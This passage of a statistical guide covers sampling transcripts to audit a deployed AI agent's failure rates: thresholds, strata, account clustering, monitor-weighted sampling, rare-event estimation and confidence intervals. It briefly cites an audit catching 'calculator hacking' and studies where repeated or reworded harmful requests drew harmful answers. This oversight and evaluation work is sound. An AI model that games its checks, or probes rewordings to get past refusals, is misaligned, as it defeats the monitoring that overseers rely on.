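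| Failures found | Threshold 5% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 6,294 |

Each number gives 95% confidence for one stratum, and a claim that several strata all meet the threshold needs a stricter calculation.

The reviewer has to choose a row before reading any transcripts. Suppose someone reads 299 transcripts, finds one failure and decides to continue to 473, hoping to find no more. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the first 299 contain no failures 5.0% of the time, and the extension lets another 2.6% of samples pass. The system therefore passes 7.6% of the time, although the reviewer would report an error of 5%. Plans that allow a sample to grow need larger samples at each stage to keep the total error at 5%.

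### The cost of the bare minimum

Requiring 299 clean transcripts makes a bad system unlikely to pass, but a good system will often fail too. If the true rate is 0.3%, less than a third of the threshold, the chance that all 299 transcripts are clean is 0.997²⁹⁹, or 41%. If six strata all had this rate and the reviewer read 299 transcripts from each, all six would pass less than 1% of the time.

Such mistakes are less common with larger samples that allow some failures. All four designs below pass a system at the 1% threshold at most 5% of the time, but they differ in how often they pass better systems.

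| Transcripts | Failures allowed | Passes at a true rate of 0.1% | At 0.3% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 41% | 22% |
| 473 | 1 | 92% | 59% | 32% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 71% | 39% |
| 1,049 | 5 | over 99% | 90% | 57% |

To choose a sample size, the developer needs two failure rates and a small acceptable risk of error for each. The first rate is the threshold, and the risk is that a system this bad passes. The second is a rate that the developer considers good and expects the system to achieve, and the risk is that a system this good fails. The reviewer starts by allowing no failures, finds the smallest sample that keeps the first risk acceptable, and checks how often a good system would pass. If it would pass too rarely, they allow one more failure and repeat the calculation.

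The closer a system's rate is to the threshold, the more transcripts it takes to show which side it is on. If the good rate is 0.1%, 473 transcripts are enough for a system with that rate to pass at least 90% of the time. If it is 0.3%, the same requirement takes 1,049. At 0.5%, which is half the threshold, a system would still fail 43% of the time with 1,049 transcripts.

Last month's measured rate is a sensible starting point for the good rate, since it was hard to beat as a forecast in OpenAI's deployment study. In the invented product with a million sessions, the budget of 3,000 transcripts is enough for a design that allows one failure in each of the six strata (6 × 473 = 2,838), but not for one that allows two (6 × 628 = 3,768).

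### How rare can a new kind of failure be?

A reviewer who wants to rule out kinds of failure that nobody has defined yet needs a much larger sample than one who knows what to look for. Before examining GPT-5.4's live traffic, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new type of misalignment occurred in it above a certain rate. They calculated that rate as follows.

1. *Occurrences.* A single odd reply could easily go unnoticed in a large sample. The team therefore counted a type as detectable only if it appeared at least 10 times.
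2. *Number of types.* They assumed that there were at most 10 new types. To keep the total risk of missing any of them at 5%, they allowed each one a risk of 5% / 10 = 0.5%. The risks of missing the separate types can add up to no more than 5%, whether or not the types are related.
3. *Expected count.* They then needed a rate at which fewer than 10 occurrences would turn up only 0.5% of the time. For rare events in a large sample, this requires an average of about 20 occurrences.
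4. *Rate.* The sample held about 700,000 items, and 20 / 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000, or one in 35,000.

If there were only one known type and one occurrence were enough to detect it, the rule of three would give a limit of 3 / 700,000, or 0.43 per 100,000. Requiring 10 occurrences raises the limit to 2.24, and also allowing for 10 types raises it to 2.86. Most of the increase therefore comes from needing to see a pattern several times before recognising it.

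The calculation assumes that the audit finds every new type with at least 10 occurrences. This is a strong assumption, since 10 occurrences in 700,000 items is one in 70,000. Williams and colleagues have one piece of evidence for it. Their automated audit, applied afterwards to a simulated release of GPT-5.1, would have caught calculator hacking. They call this evidence limited because it concerns a single, relatively common behaviour. If the audit recognised only half of the occurrences, the limit would double to 5.7 per 100,000. If it never recognised a certain type, that type could be common and still go undetected.

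The audit of GPT-5.4's live traffic found no new types of failure, but this is only weak evidence against the rarest ones. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a million.

Under the same rules, a small stratum has a very high limit. In a sample of 300 sessions, a new type of failure would have to occur in about 6.5% of sessions for the reviewer to count on seeing it 10 times. A careful human reader may notice a pattern after only two or three occurrences, which would lower the limit. Even so, 300 transcripts are far better for checking a known failure than for discovering an unknown one.

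### Several sessions from one account

The formulas above assume that each transcript is an independent draw, but sessions from the same account often resemble each other because the customer gives the agent similar tasks, tools and instructions. A badly written instruction that causes a failure in one session may well cause another in the next.

The *intra-account correlation* measures this resemblance. It is the share of the total variation in failures that lies between accounts. At 0, two sessions from one account are no more alike than any other two. At 1, either all of an account's sessions fail or none do. If a reviewer draws accounts first and then takes *B* sessions from each, the variance of the estimated failure rate grows by a factor called the *design effect*:

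design effect = 1 + correlation × (*B* − 1)

Suppose a reviewer draws 30 accounts and reads 10 sessions from each, with a within-account correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.9, so the 300 sessions are as precise as a simple random sample of 300 / 1.9, or about 158, sessions. This number is the *effective sample size*. If all 300 sessions are clean, the upper bound is about 1.9%, compared with 1% for 300 independent sessions. To reach 1%, the reviewer needs ten sessions from each of 57 accounts, or one session from each of 299.

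In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, Anglin (2026) tested what happens when researchers ignore this while using language models to sort texts into categories, where one person has often written many of the texts. Anglin simulated 2,000 people with 60 texts each. The model was right 90% of the time on average, but its accuracy varied from person to person, with a correlation of about 0.1. Anglin then repeatedly drew between 5 and 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts each, and counted how often 95% intervals contained the true accuracy.

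With about 30 texts per person, a standard interval that treated every text as independent had coverage of only about 65%, meaning it contained the true value about 65% of the time. Using the effective sample size fixed most of this shortfall (93.0% coverage with 20 people), and also correcting for the small number of people fixed nearly all of it (94.7%). With about 3 texts per person the problem was much smaller, and even an uncorrected resampling method reached about 92%.

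For a fixed number of texts, the margin of error is smaller when the texts come from more people. In one of Anglin's calculations, again with a correlation of 0.1, 400 texts gave a margin of error of 4.3 percentage points when each person contributed 10 texts, and 9.3 points when each contributed 50. So if a stratum contains many accounts, it is better to sample many of them and take only a few sessions from each.

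A reviewer who draws sessions at random from the whole stratum, without choosing accounts first, doesn't need the correction to estimate that month's failure rate. Some accounts will supply several sessions, but every session still had the same chance of selection. In Anglin's simulations, uncorrected intervals covered the true value about 95% of the time when texts came directly from the whole population. The reviewer does need the correction to draw conclusions about future customers. If 12 companies produce all the sessions in a stratum, 299 clean sessions are good evidence about those companies but weak evidence about a new customer.

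The simulations used an average error rate of 10%, far above the 1% threshold here, and Anglin gives no typical values for the correlation. A reviewer also can't estimate the correlation from a sample without failures, because its results don't vary. The estimate has to come from earlier months or a larger stratum, and trying more than one value is worthwhile. For 300 sessions from 30 accounts, a correlation of 0.05 gives an effective sample size of 207, while 0.3 gives only 81.

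### Minimum sizes in official statistics

Statistical agencies also have to decide when a group is too small to report. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, set out the rules of the main US agency for health statistics. It suppresses a percentage if either the actual or the effective sample size is below 30. For larger samples, the decision depends on the width of the two-sided 95% interval, calculated with an exact method that a later section explains:

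- With a width of 5 percentage points or less, the agency can publish the estimate.
- With a width of 30 points or more, it suppresses the estimate.
- In between, it suppresses the estimate if the interval is wider than 130% of the estimate itself.

Before publication, a statistician also reviews any estimate based on zero events and any survey estimate whose margin of error is calculated from too few sampled areas.

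These rules are for deciding whether a percentage is stable enough to print, and they are too lenient for showing that failures are rare. A sample of 30 clean transcripts meets the minimum size, but its one-sided upper bound is 9.5%. With 72 clean transcripts, the interval is just under 5 points wide, so the result could be published after review, even though the true rate could be several times a 1% threshold. A sample of 300 transcripts with 3 failures doesn't need review for having too few failures. Its interval of 0.2% to 2.9% is narrow enough to publish but doesn't show whether the true rate is above or below 1%.

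The 130% rule has the opposite problem. In an example from Parker and colleagues, based on a national survey, an estimated 0.5% of non-Hispanic white children had elevated blood pressure, with an interval 1.6 points wide. The estimate for non-Hispanic Black children was 2.0%, with an interval 6.1 points wide. Both intervals are about three times as wide as their estimates, but the agency can publish the first because its width is below 5 points, and has to suppress the second. An auditor who applied this rule to an agent would suppress the results for many small strata with a few failures, which may be the ones that most need attention.

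The standards handle clustering badly when there are no events. The usual formula for the effective sample size then divides zero by zero, so the agency uses the actual sample size instead. For the 300 clean sessions from 30 accounts, this would give an upper bound of 1% when 1.9% is more realistic. An auditor would do better to assume a correlation between sessions from the same account, based on other data.

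Two parts of the standards are worth adopting. The agency fixes its rules before it sees the estimates, and it requires a footnote whenever it suppresses an estimate or prints one it considers unreliable. Its minimum of 30 can also be used to flag strata with very small samples. But the minimum for a failure rate should be calculated from the threshold, and a 1% threshold requires 300 transcripts.

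### When a stratum cannot reach its minimum

Some strata contain fewer than 299 sessions, or too few that anyone may read. The reviewer then has four options.

**Reviewing every session** eliminates sampling error, so the failure rate for that month is exact if the labels are right. Reviewing almost every session also helps, because each clean session leaves fewer that could contain a failure. The formulas above do not account for this effect, which is small in a large stratum. If 1% of sessions fail, a 95% chance of catching at least one failure requires a sample of 277 sessions out of 2,000, 225 out of 500 or 95 out of 100. The smallest stratum in the invented product has 2,000 sessions, so it needs 277 rather than 299.

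A complete review describes only the sessions that took place. For a prediction about next month, the 100 sessions are a sample of what the agent might do. Even if all 100 were clean, the upper bound on the underlying rate would be 3%.

**A longer window supplies more transcripts.** A stratum with 100 sessions a month supplies 300 in three months, but the combined rate is an average over that period, and the agent may have changed in the meantime. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical failure category, failure rates varied more within the life of one model than between successive models, though they note that changes to the system's instructions and other settings complicate the comparison. A long window is safest when the model, its tools and its instructions have stayed the same. If the developer replaced the model in the third month, the transcripts from the first two months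 are evidence about a system that is no longer running.

The reviewer can merge a stratum that has too few transcripts with a similar one, following the rules in the previous section, and draw the required number from both together. The result then applies only to the merged group, so a high failure rate in the smaller stratum can go unnoticed.

If none of these options is acceptable, the reviewer can **report the result as undetermined**. For example, when 40 transcripts from a stratum of several thousand contain no failures, the reviewer would give the stratum's size, the number of transcripts read, the number of failures and the upper bound of 7.2%, and state that the sample is too small to show whether the failure rate is below 1%. Leaving the row out, as the health agency does with its smallest groups, could make readers think the agent had passed everywhere.

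## How should a fixed review budget be divided among the strata?

The best way to divide a review budget depends on whether the reviewer mainly wants the failure rate of all traffic or a separate rate for each stratum. An estimate for all traffic is most precise when most of the transcripts come from the largest strata. Comparing every stratum with a threshold requires a minimum number of transcripts from each one, including the smallest. The invented product with 1,000,000 sessions, six strata and a budget of 3,000 transcripts shows how much these aims conflict.

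### Three ways to divide 3,000 transcripts

*Proportional allocation* gives each stratum a share of the budget equal to its share of the traffic. Approved-routine sessions make up 70% of the traffic, so they get 2,100 of the 3,000 transcripts.

*Neyman allocation* gives the most precise estimate of the overall failure rate for a fixed number of transcripts. Each stratum's share is proportional to its size times its standard deviation, which for a failure rate *p* is √(*p*(1 − *p*)). The developer must therefore guess the rates before sampling, perhaps from earlier months. With a guess of 0.2% for approved-routine sessions, the product is 700,000 × √(0.002 × 0.998) = 31,274. The products for all six strata add up to 52,029, so approved-routine gets 3,000 × 31,274 / 52,029 = 1,803 transcripts.

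An allocation *with a floor* first gives every stratum 300 transcripts, just above the 299 clean ones that a 1% threshold requires. It then divides the remaining 1,200 among the strata in proportion to their size.

| Stratum (invented example) | Guessed failure rate | Proportional | Neyman | Floor of 300 | Sessions per transcript with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved-routine | 0.2% | 2,100 | 1,803 | 1,140 | 614 |
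| Approved-sensitive | 0.3% | 180 | 189 | 372 | 161 |
| Auto-approved-routine | 0.4% | 540 | 655 | 516 | 349 |
| Auto-approved-sensitive | 1% | 60 | 115 | 324 | 62 |
| Unattended-routine | 1% | 114 | 218 | 346 | 110 |
| Unattended-sensitive | 3% | 6 | 20 | 302 | 6.6 |

Under both proportional and Neyman allocation, four of the six strata get fewer than 299 transcripts. That is too few to show that a stratum's failure rate is below 1%, even if every transcript reviewed from it were clean.

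These allocations could also miss a serious problem. The guessed failure rate of 3% for unattended-sensitive sessions is three times the threshold. If it is right, the six transcripts from proportional allocation have an 83% chance of containing no failures, and the 20 from Neyman allocation have a 54% chance. The 302 transcripts from the floor would almost certainly contain at least one failure, and about nine on average.

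### The overall estimate and its precision

To estimate the overall failure rate, the reviewer multiplies each stratum's sample rate by its share of the traffic and adds the results:

overall rate = Σ *W*ₕ × *p*ₕ

Here *W*ₕ is the share of all sessions that belong to stratum *h*, and *p*ₕ is the failure rate in its sample. Weighting each failure by the number of sessions its transcript represents gives the same answer. With the floor, a failure in approved-routine counts as 614 failing sessions and raises the overall rate by 0.06 percentage points, while a failure in unattended-sensitive counts as 6.6 and raises it by less than 0.001 points. Under proportional allocation, every transcript has a weight of about 333.

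The estimated variance of the overall rate is:

variance = Σ *W*ₕ² × (1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ) × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / (*n*ₕ − 1)

where *n*ₕ is the number of transcripts read from the stratum and *N*ₕ is the number of sessions in it. The term 1 − *n*ₕ/*N*ₕ is the finite-population correction, which reduces the variance because the reviewer has already seen part of the stratum. With the floor it is 0.998 for approved-routine and 0.85 for unattended-sensitive, where the reviewer reads 15% of all sessions. A stratum without failures adds nothing to this estimated variance, however few transcripts it supplied, so a small variance is no evidence that every stratum is safe.

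If the guessed rates are right, the overall failure rate is 0.294%. The 95% margin of error (1.96 times the square root of the variance) is 0.193 percentage points with proportional allocation, 0.186 with Neyman allocation and 0.214 with the floor. This approximation is rough when a sample contains so few failures, but it is good enough for comparing the three plans. The floor makes the margin about 11% wider than proportional allocation does. A simple random sample of about 2,460 transcripts would be as precise as the plan with the floor, so the floor reduces the precision of the overall estimate as much as losing 540 transcripts would.

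If the floor were raised to 473 transcripts per stratum, each stratum could have one failure and still meet the 1% threshold, so good systems would fail the check less often. But almost nothing would be left for approved-routine sessions, and the margin for the overall rate would grow to about 0.28 points.

### Why Neyman allocation neglects the smallest stratum

Reviewing one more transcript from a stratum reduces the variance of the estimated overall rate by roughly *W*ₕ² × *p*ₕ(1 − *p*ₕ) / *n*ₕ². The variance is lowest when this reduction is the same in every stratum, since otherwise moving a review from a stratum with a smaller reduction to one with a larger reduction would lower it further. Solving for *n*ₕ gives Neyman's rule.

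The unattended-sensitive stratum has a *W*ₕ of 0.002, which is 0.000004 when squared, so even a large error in this stratum's rate hardly changes the overall rate. If the reviewer starts from the Neyman allocation and moves 282 transcripts from approved-routine to unattended-sensitive, the smaller stratum then has 302. Its better estimate reduces the overall variance by 0.6%, but the worse estimate for the large stratum increases it by 11%.

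Guessing a higher failure rate for the small stratum would make little difference. The standard deviation is greatest at a failure rate of 50%, and even with that guess Neyman allocation would give the unattended-sensitive stratum only 57 transcripts.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro consider Neyman allocation generally infeasible for monitoring deployed classifiers, because estimating the variance in each stratum would take a lot of labelled data. The developer can guess the variances from earlier months' results, but a stratum with no failures last month would get a guessed failure rate of zero and therefore no transcripts this month. The developer should use a plausible nonzero rate instead.

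In the invented product, Neyman allocation makes the overall margin only 4% narrower than proportional allocation does. The audit has to reach a conclusion about every stratum, so the floor is the better choice.

### Drawing suspicious transcripts more often

Sessions within a stratum also differ in how likely they are to contain a failure. Many developers already run automatic monitors that could give each session a risk score. The reviewer can draw high-scoring sessions more often and weight each sampled session by 1 divided by its chance of selection. The estimate stays unbiased even if the scores are poor, as long as every session has a known, nonzero chance of selection.

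The image-sharing platform Pinterest uses this method every day to estimate what share of views went to content that broke a given policy. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which had been running for over a year across several policies.

Each item first gets a priority, which the paper calls a sampling weight:

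priority = views^ν × (score^γ + ε)

The score comes from Pinterest's existing safety models. Items without a score get a substitute, such as the day's median, so new content stays in the sampling frame. The exponents ν and γ control how much views and scores affect an item's priority. With γ = 0, Pinterest samples by views alone, and with both exponents at 0 it samples all items about equally. The small constant ε keeps the priority of low-scoring items above zero.

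An item's chance of selection in a single draw is its priority divided by the sum of all priorities. To avoid holding tens of millions of items in memory, the system gives each one a random number *U* between 0 and 1, calculates −ln(*U*) / priority, and keeps the items with the smallest results. High-priority items tend to get smaller results, so they enter the sample more often.

A language model then labels the sampled items (a later section covers how such labels can be wrong). Pinterest corrects for the uneven sampling with the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator, which divides each item's contribution by its chance of selection:

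share of violating views = Σ(views × violation / chance) / Σ(views / chance)

where violation is 1 or 0. If two items have the same number of views but one was ten times as likely to be drawn, it counts for a tenth as much. The estimator assumes that an item can be drawn more than once, which Pinterest also supports. The random-number procedure described above never draws an item twice, so it needs a slightly different formula, but the two approaches give similar results in large populations.

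Uneven weights reduce precision, so the dashboards also report an effective sample size, (Σ*a*)² / Σ*a*², where *a* is an item's views divided by its chance of selection. For the invented product with the floor, this formula gives about 1,970 transcripts, below the 2,460 calculated above. It is too pessimistic here because it ignores the higher failure rates in strata with small weights. It is still a useful warning because it needs only the weights and can be calculated before anyone reads a transcript.

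Staff can also use the same sample to estimate the violation rate for separate groups, because Pinterest stores how each sampled item's views were divided by viewer country, age of the content and part of the product, such as search or the home feed. Each estimate is only as precise as the sampled items in that group allow. Pinterest labels 10,000 to 100,000 items a day in the three policy areas the paper describes, so even a small group may contain a fair number.

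### What Pinterest gained

In the three policy areas, violating items were 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as common in samples drawn using risk scores as in samples drawn by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the violation rates confidential, but they report the smallest change between two weekly averages that the system can detect 80% of the time. This is 6.0% of the area's average rate with 50,000 labels a day, 6.5% with 100,000 and 5.0% with 10,000. The area with the fewest labels has the smallest detectable change because the areas also differ in how common violations are and how good the scores are. For comparison, the overall margin in the invented product is about 73% of the estimated rate.

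Dobi and colleagues also simulated 300,000 items, of which 0.5% broke the policy. Using the scores to choose the sample made the intervals clearly narrower. However, the simulated scores separated violating items from the rest well, averaging 0.8 and 0.2 respectively, and a monitor for a new kind of agent failure may be much less accurate.

When Pinterest changes its scoring model, it draws samples with both the old and new versions and checks that the estimates agree within their margins of error. A developer who updates a monitor could do the same. A difference larger than chance would explain would suggest an error in the recorded selection probabilities.

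### When one failure dominates the estimate

Finding more failures does not necessarily make the estimate more precise. In another invented example, suppose 1,400 of the 700,000 approved-routine sessions contain a failure, a rate of 0.2%. A monitor flags 7,000 sessions as suspicious, including half of those with failures. A reviewer who can read 1,140 transcripts draws 570 from the flagged sessions and 570 from the rest. Each flagged transcript then has a weight of about 12, and each unflagged one about 1,216.

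The flagged transcripts will contain about 57 failures, which represent 700 failing sessions. The unflagged ones will contain 0.6 failures on average, so the estimate depends heavily on whether the reviewer happens to find one.

| Failures in 570 unflagged transcripts | Chance | Estimated failing sessions | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56% | 700 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 32% | 1,916 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 9% | 3,132 | 0.45% |

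More than half the time, the estimate is half the true rate. If the reviewer finds one unflagged failure, that transcript accounts for 63% of the estimate. The sample contains about 25 times as many failures as a simple random sample of 1,140 would, but the standard error is practically the same, at 0.13 percentage points.

A better division is about 100 flagged transcripts and 1,040 unflagged ones, which reduces the standard error by 23%. This is Neyman allocation again, with flagged and unflagged sessions as the two strata. Most of the uncertainty is about failures the monitor missed, so most of the transcripts read should be unflagged.

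The original plan works much better with an accurate monitor. If the monitor caught 95% of failures, an even split would reduce the standard error to about a third of what a simple random sample would give. Finding one unflagged failure in the sample would still nearly double the estimate, but this would happen in only about 6% of samples.

Dobi and colleagues acknowledge that when violations are very rare, a few heavily weighted items can dominate the day's estimate. Pinterest therefore keeps the sampled items for staff to check. A reviewer of agent transcripts should likewise keep the sampled transcripts for checking, and should report how much of the estimate comes from the most heavily weighted failure.

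Reviewers should therefore always draw part of their sample at random from the unflagged transcripts, and a large part if they know little about the monitor's accuracy. Skipping the unflagged transcripts would save reading, but no weight could correct for the failures among them. In this example, reviewers would keep reporting 0.10% however many flagged transcripts they read.

### Combining strata with risk scores

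Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's stratified importance sampling divides the budget among the strata in proportion to their size and uses risk scores only to choose items within each stratum. Each sampled item's weight is its ordinary chance of selection within the stratum divided by its actual chance.

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro tested the method on six datasets by comparing its squared error with that of simple random sampling. An efficiency of 2 in the table means that the method's average squared error is half as large, so a simple random sample would need about twice as many labels to match it. The private dataset, with 342,035 items and an error rate of 0.44%, is closest to what someone auditing a deployed agent would face.

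| Dataset and labels | Strata only | Scores only | Strata and scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private dataset, 500 | 2.57 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Private dataset, 2,500 | 2.43 | 4.86 | 4.53 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| Breast cancer, 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |
| Credit default, 500 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 1.42 |
| Smaller digits dataset, 80 | not shown | 3.44 | 2.20 |

Combining scores with strata usually helped. In the breast cancer data, scores alone did worse than random sampling, but adding strata made them do better than it. The combination did worse than scores alone on the smaller digits dataset, and no better on the private one with 2,500 labels, where the difference is well within the margin of error. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro prove that adding scores to strata improves the estimate only if it lowers the average variance across the strata, weighted by their size. The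 variance may still increase in some strata.

Adaptive methods, which use the first labels to decide what to draw next, did better still on MNIST, with an efficiency of 10.31 for 100 labels. Their advantage on the breast cancer data was small and disappeared for most sample sizes. They also need labels to arrive in several rounds.

All these results concern the overall error rate. Because the method allocates labels proportionally, the invented product's smallest stratum would still get only six transcripts. A reviewer could start from the floor instead, but the simple upper bound would not apply if the scores affected which sessions were chosen, because it assumes that every session in the stratum had the same chance of selection. If most of 300 clean transcripts came from flagged sessions, they would not show that the whole stratum's failure rate is below 1%.

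A sensible compromise is to draw the first 300 transcripts in each stratum uniformly at random and use them for the comparison with the threshold. The reviewer can then use risk scores to choose the other 1,200. To estimate the overall rate, they can combine both sets, weighting each transcript by 1 divided by its chance of being selected in either draw.

### Estimating failures too rare to appear in a sample

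Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling in future deployment simulations to estimate failures too rare for a uniform sample. They warn that it would not be enough if a new model can do things that old conversations give it no chance to do.

Researchers have tested related methods on rare model outputs. These methods generate new outputs instead of reading stored ones, so they can deliberately make failures more common and then correct for this. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random inputs make small models produce a particular token. They measured the true probabilities, which were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with about 4.3 billion random inputs per test, but each method could run the model only 65,536 times. Importance sampling, which searches for inputs that trigger the token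 and reweights them, did best. Extrapolating from the model's internal activity did worse, but still better than random sampling.

Importance sampling fails if the search finds no triggering input, because the estimate is then zero. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) introduces a method that reaches the rare event through a series of less rare ones. It often beat the best earlier method when overestimates and underestimates counted equally. When underestimates counted much more, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. Parulekar and Liu suggest that such a method may be preferable in audits for catastrophic risks.

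In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict the worst result in a large set of queries from a much smaller set. For each query, they measured the probability of a harmful answer, which can be above zero even if the model refused when tested once. They fitted a line to the ten riskiest queries, on a suitable scale, and extended it. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Both sets came from the same source, so they did not test how well the forecasts work when users change what they ask.

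*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes the method closest to risk-score sampling. Angell, Singhal and colleagues alter a model's internal activity to make it less safe, sample answers from the altered model and weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it, compared with the altered one. If the altered model is 1,000 times as likely to write a harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also mix some of the original model into the altered one so that any answer the original could give remains possible. This serves the same purpose as keeping a random share of unsuspicious traffic.

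Their results also show that testing a request once, in one wording, can miss harmful behaviour. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when asked each one once. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once. For another model, Phi-4, rephrasing a question about spreading xenophobia raised the probability of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%.

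The method needs access to a model's internal workings, which outside auditors often lack. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's answers. RareTrap generates random prompts, then repeatedly keeps those that produce the most extreme answers and creates variations of them. If it keeps the top 10% three times and 20% of the final answers are extreme enough to count, the estimated probability of such an answer is 0.1³ × 0.2, or one in 5,000. RareTrap needed as few as 200 answers to estimate how often models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrote extremely long responses.

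Eshra and colleagues caution that these probabilities apply to their artificial prompts and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in deployment. All five studies differ from an audit of live traffic in this way, because none drew its inputs from a product's users. Angell and colleagues propose estimating failure rates for natural prompts as future work. They also describe how to extend their method to conversations with several turns, which would require a model of how users respond. For an agent, it would also require simulating the results of tool calls.

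## Which intervals hold when a stratum has few transcripts or no failures?

The textbook interval for a failure rate takes the rate in the sample and adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors:

p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂) / *n*)

Here p̂ is the share of failures among *n* transcripts. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which implies that the average of many independent observations roughly follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve. This curve fits the distribution of p̂ poorly when there are few failures.

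If the sample contains no failures, p̂ and the standard error are both zero. The interval then runs from 0% to 0%, whether the reviewer read 6 transcripts or 302. With 1 failure in 40 transcripts, it runs from −2.3% to 7.3%. The lower end is negative whenever a sample of at least 14 transcripts contains one, two or three failures.

An interval that is too short is harder to notice than one that includes negative failure rates. If the true rate is exactly 1% and a reviewer reads 300 transcripts, the textbook 95% interval contains the true rate only 80% of the time. Nearly all the misses come from the 20% of samples with zero or one failure, whose intervals lie entirely below 1%. If a system passes when its whole interval is below 1%, this one would pass about one time in five.

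### Three better intervals

The *Clopper–Pearson interval*, also called the exact interval, uses the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each number of failures in *n* independent draws. If the reviewer found *k* failures, the upper end is the rate at which *k* or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. The lower end is the rate at which *k* or more would have a 2.5% chance. Software calculates both from the beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1:

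lower = 2.5% point of Beta(*k*, *n* − *k* + 1), upper = 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + 1, *n* − *k*)

With no failures in *n* transcripts, the interval runs from 0 to 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*). Replacing 0.025 with 0.05 gives the one-sided upper bound from the earlier sections, which for no failures in 6 transcripts is 1 − 0.05^(1/6) = 39.3%.

The *Wilson interval* keeps the normal curve but uses it differently. For each possible true rate *p*, it asks whether the sample rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of *p*, and it calculates the standard error from *p* instead of from the sample. The interval contains every *p* that passes. Solving the resulting quadratic equation, with *z* = 1.96, gives:

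(p̂ + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 1 failure in 40 transcripts, the Wilson interval is (0.073 ± 0.068) / 1.096, or 0.4% to 12.9%. With no failures, the upper end is *z*²/(*n* + *z*²), so the interval never has zero width.

The *Jeffreys interval* is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior, which describes what rates are plausible before anyone sees the data. The Jeffreys prior has the same effect as adding half a failure and half a clean transcript to the sample. The interval runs from the 2.5% point to the 97.5% point of Beta(*k* + ½, *n* − *k* + ½), except that by convention the lower end is zero when there are no failures.

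The last column of the table gives each method's coverage when the true rate is 1% and the sample has 300 transcripts.

| Method (two-sided 95%) | 0 of 6 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 302 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 0% to 0% | −2.3% to 7.3% | 0% to 0% | 80% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 45.9% | 0.1% to 13.2% | 0% to 1.21% | 99% |
| Wilson | 0% to 39.0% | 0.4% to 12.9% | 0% to 1.26% | 97% |
| Jeffreys | 0% to 33.0% | 0.3% to 11.1% | 0% to 0.83% | 92% |

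No method can have exactly 95% coverage at every true rate, because the number of failures is always a whole number. Each possible count gives one interval, and coverage jumps when the true rate crosses an endpoint of one of these intervals. Clopper–Pearson keeps coverage at or above 95% at every true rate, while Wilson and Jeffreys stay near 95% on average but drop below it at some rates.

Anglin compared several methods over many sample sizes and error rates. The textbook interval's coverage was consistently below 95%. The Wilson interval's coverage was usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%, and at worst was 89%, with 11 items and an error rate of 5%. The Agresti–Coull interval, which adds about two failures and two successes before applying the textbook formula, never had coverage below 92.5%. Anglin prefers it, but considers Wilson and Clopper–Pearson reasonable too. Brown, Cai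 and DasGupta (2001), in an older and much-cited comparison, recommended Wilson or Jeffreys for small samples.

The extra safety of Clopper–Pearson costs little width. For 3 failures in 300, its interval is 2.7 percentage points wide and Wilson's is 2.6.

### Safety claims and descriptions

A developer who claims that a stratum's failure rate is below 1% needs a limit on the chance that the claim is wrong. Average coverage doesn't provide one, because coverage may be poor at the true rate. The next table shows one-sided 95% upper bounds, how many clean transcripts each method requires before its bound falls below 1%, and how often a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1% would produce that many transcripts with no failures.

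| Method | 0 of 6 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 302 | Clean transcripts needed | A system at 1% passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clopper–Pearson | 39.3% | 11.3% | 0.99% | 299 | 5.0% |
| Wilson | 31.1% | 10.5% | 0.89% | 268 | 6.8% |
| Jeffreys | 26.4% | 9.4% | 0.63% | 191 | 14.7% |

With the Jeffreys bound, a developer could stop after 191 clean transcripts and would pass a system at the threshold nearly three times as often as the stated 5%. The Jeffreys prior puts a lot of its weight on rates close to zero. That may be a fair belief about a well-tested system, but an auditor who is checking whether the system is safe shouldn't assume it. (The next section covers priors learned from other strata.)

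Statisticians often criticise Clopper–Pearson as too conservative, and its 99% coverage in the first table supports them. The criticism matters much less for a one-sided bound with a planned sample size. With 299 transcripts, the error rate at the threshold is almost exactly the permitted 5%, so another method could use fewer transcripts only by making more errors.

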